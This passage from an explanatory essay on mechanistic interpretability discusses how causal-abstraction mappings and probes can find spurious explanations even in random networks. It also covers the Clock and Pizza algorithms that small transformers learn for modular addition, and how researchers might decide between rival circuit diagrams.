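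Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the second part of the sentence repeats the names in the same order or in reverse. With a complicated enough mapping, its interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

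When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names they had not used to fit it, its accuracy fell from perfect to low. A mapping that matched a real step in the model should have worked for "Juana and Kristi" as well as for "Mary and John".

Linear mappings were harder to fit to untrained models, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training. That seems a good reason to prefer linear mappings, but they would miss information that some networks appear to store in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

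### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to follow the task. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for network research. Researchers should apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights and see whether it finds equally good explanations there. The probability of a score this high arising from a random network is then roughly:

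```
p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tried)
```

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this check to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did. Much of this information is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers, so comparing a probe with guessing overstates what the model has learned.

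A network with random weights can still have a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and an explanation of how such a network works need not be wrong. A dead salmon is a better comparison for Sutter and colleagues' random language models, which could not do the task that the diagram was supposed to explain.

### Adding on a clock face

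Researchers have had more success with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count restarts after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to do this addition on a 113-hour clock.

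They concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, which are enough to fix a point on a circle. It combines them using a rule from school trigonometry, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

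```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
```

A similar rule holds for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

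Nanda and colleagues traced this method in the weights. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of sines and cosines for the five circles, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of their size. Along the directions those weights pick out, the formulas for the sum of the two angles explain more than 90 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity. Removing the five circles reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing every other frequency improved it slightly. A diagram could give the right sums without matching any of these findings.

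The same evidence did not show that other networks add this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second method in very similar networks that added on a 59-hour clock. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and the second method the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and uses its direction from the centre. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is near the centre, in the direction 15° past 12. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock again.

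The Pizza method has trouble with two numbers that are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their halfway point is the centre, which has no direction. The pair 2 and 8 has the same halfway point but a different sum. So a network that uses this method should give less confident answers when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The distance between the numbers makes no difference in the Clock method.

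Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on distance in networks with fixed attention but not in those with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in one of the fixed-attention networks, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores for the possible answers, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Both formulas predict the correct sum, so researchers could tell the methods apart only because they had worked out what else each one implied. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Many networks contained several imperfect Pizzas side by side.

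Later work has found more similarities among these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to many possibilities, and only one answer is consistent with all the groups. Similarly, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to arrive at a common structure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found circles and trigonometric rules in a network that produces images of the answers.

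Modular multiplication looked much messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been using the wrong coordinates. The network it studied turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5 on that clock. This is close to how the device in Craver's example multiplies, though a person doesn't multiply that way.

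### Matching the replies to the problems

One reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. Physicists, for example, have long used two formulations of classical mechanics that involve different basic quantities but make the same predictions. This reply works when rival diagrams agree about everything someone will want to predict or change, but it fails when they agree on the tested inputs and differ on new ones, which is when someone relying on a diagram most needs to know which is right.

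Restricting the mappings addresses Sutter and colleagues' problem, since a simple mapping cannot perform the task itself. Testing the mapping on new names or new kinds of sentence helps for the same reason. But restricting the mappings does little for the tiny XOR network, where they were already simple. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle that case either, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account.

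*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which simplicity cannot help researchers choose a circuit. Two neurons each copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. A circuit with only one of the neurons gives every right answer, as does a circuit with only the other, and neither is simpler. But if an experimenter forces one neuron on while the input is off, the network's output turns on, whereas a circuit without that neuron implies that it will stay off. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every such experiment. Researchers therefore need more kinds of intervention when a network has redundant routes, though in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the routes.

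Comparing a result with random networks guards against methods that find an explanation in any network, but it cannot be used to choose between two explanations that both do much better on the trained network than on random ones.

Rival diagrams of a network can sometimes both be correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so a circuit always has more than one interpretation. The Clock and the more abstract algorithm can both be true of the same network, just as "the ones wheel moves the tens wheel" and "the ones carry to the tens" can both be true of an adding machine. Learned features may be another case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that they are not the only way to divide up a network's activity, so an attribution graph may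 not be the only good graph of a given answer. Accepting several descriptions is reasonable as long as they could all be true together. If two diagrams imply different results for the same intervention on the same parts, at least one is wrong.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which causal claim they are making, which interventions they used and which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. They illustrate the problem with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Following the recommendation doesn't rule out any rival diagrams, but it keeps people from assuming that only one diagram fits the evidence.

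For the sentence about Mary and John, such a statement would leave open whether a different set of heads could do as well as the 26 in the circuit. That is quite possible, since GPT-2 small has backup heads. Wang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of what the name movers do than that only these 26 heads would pass as the circuit.
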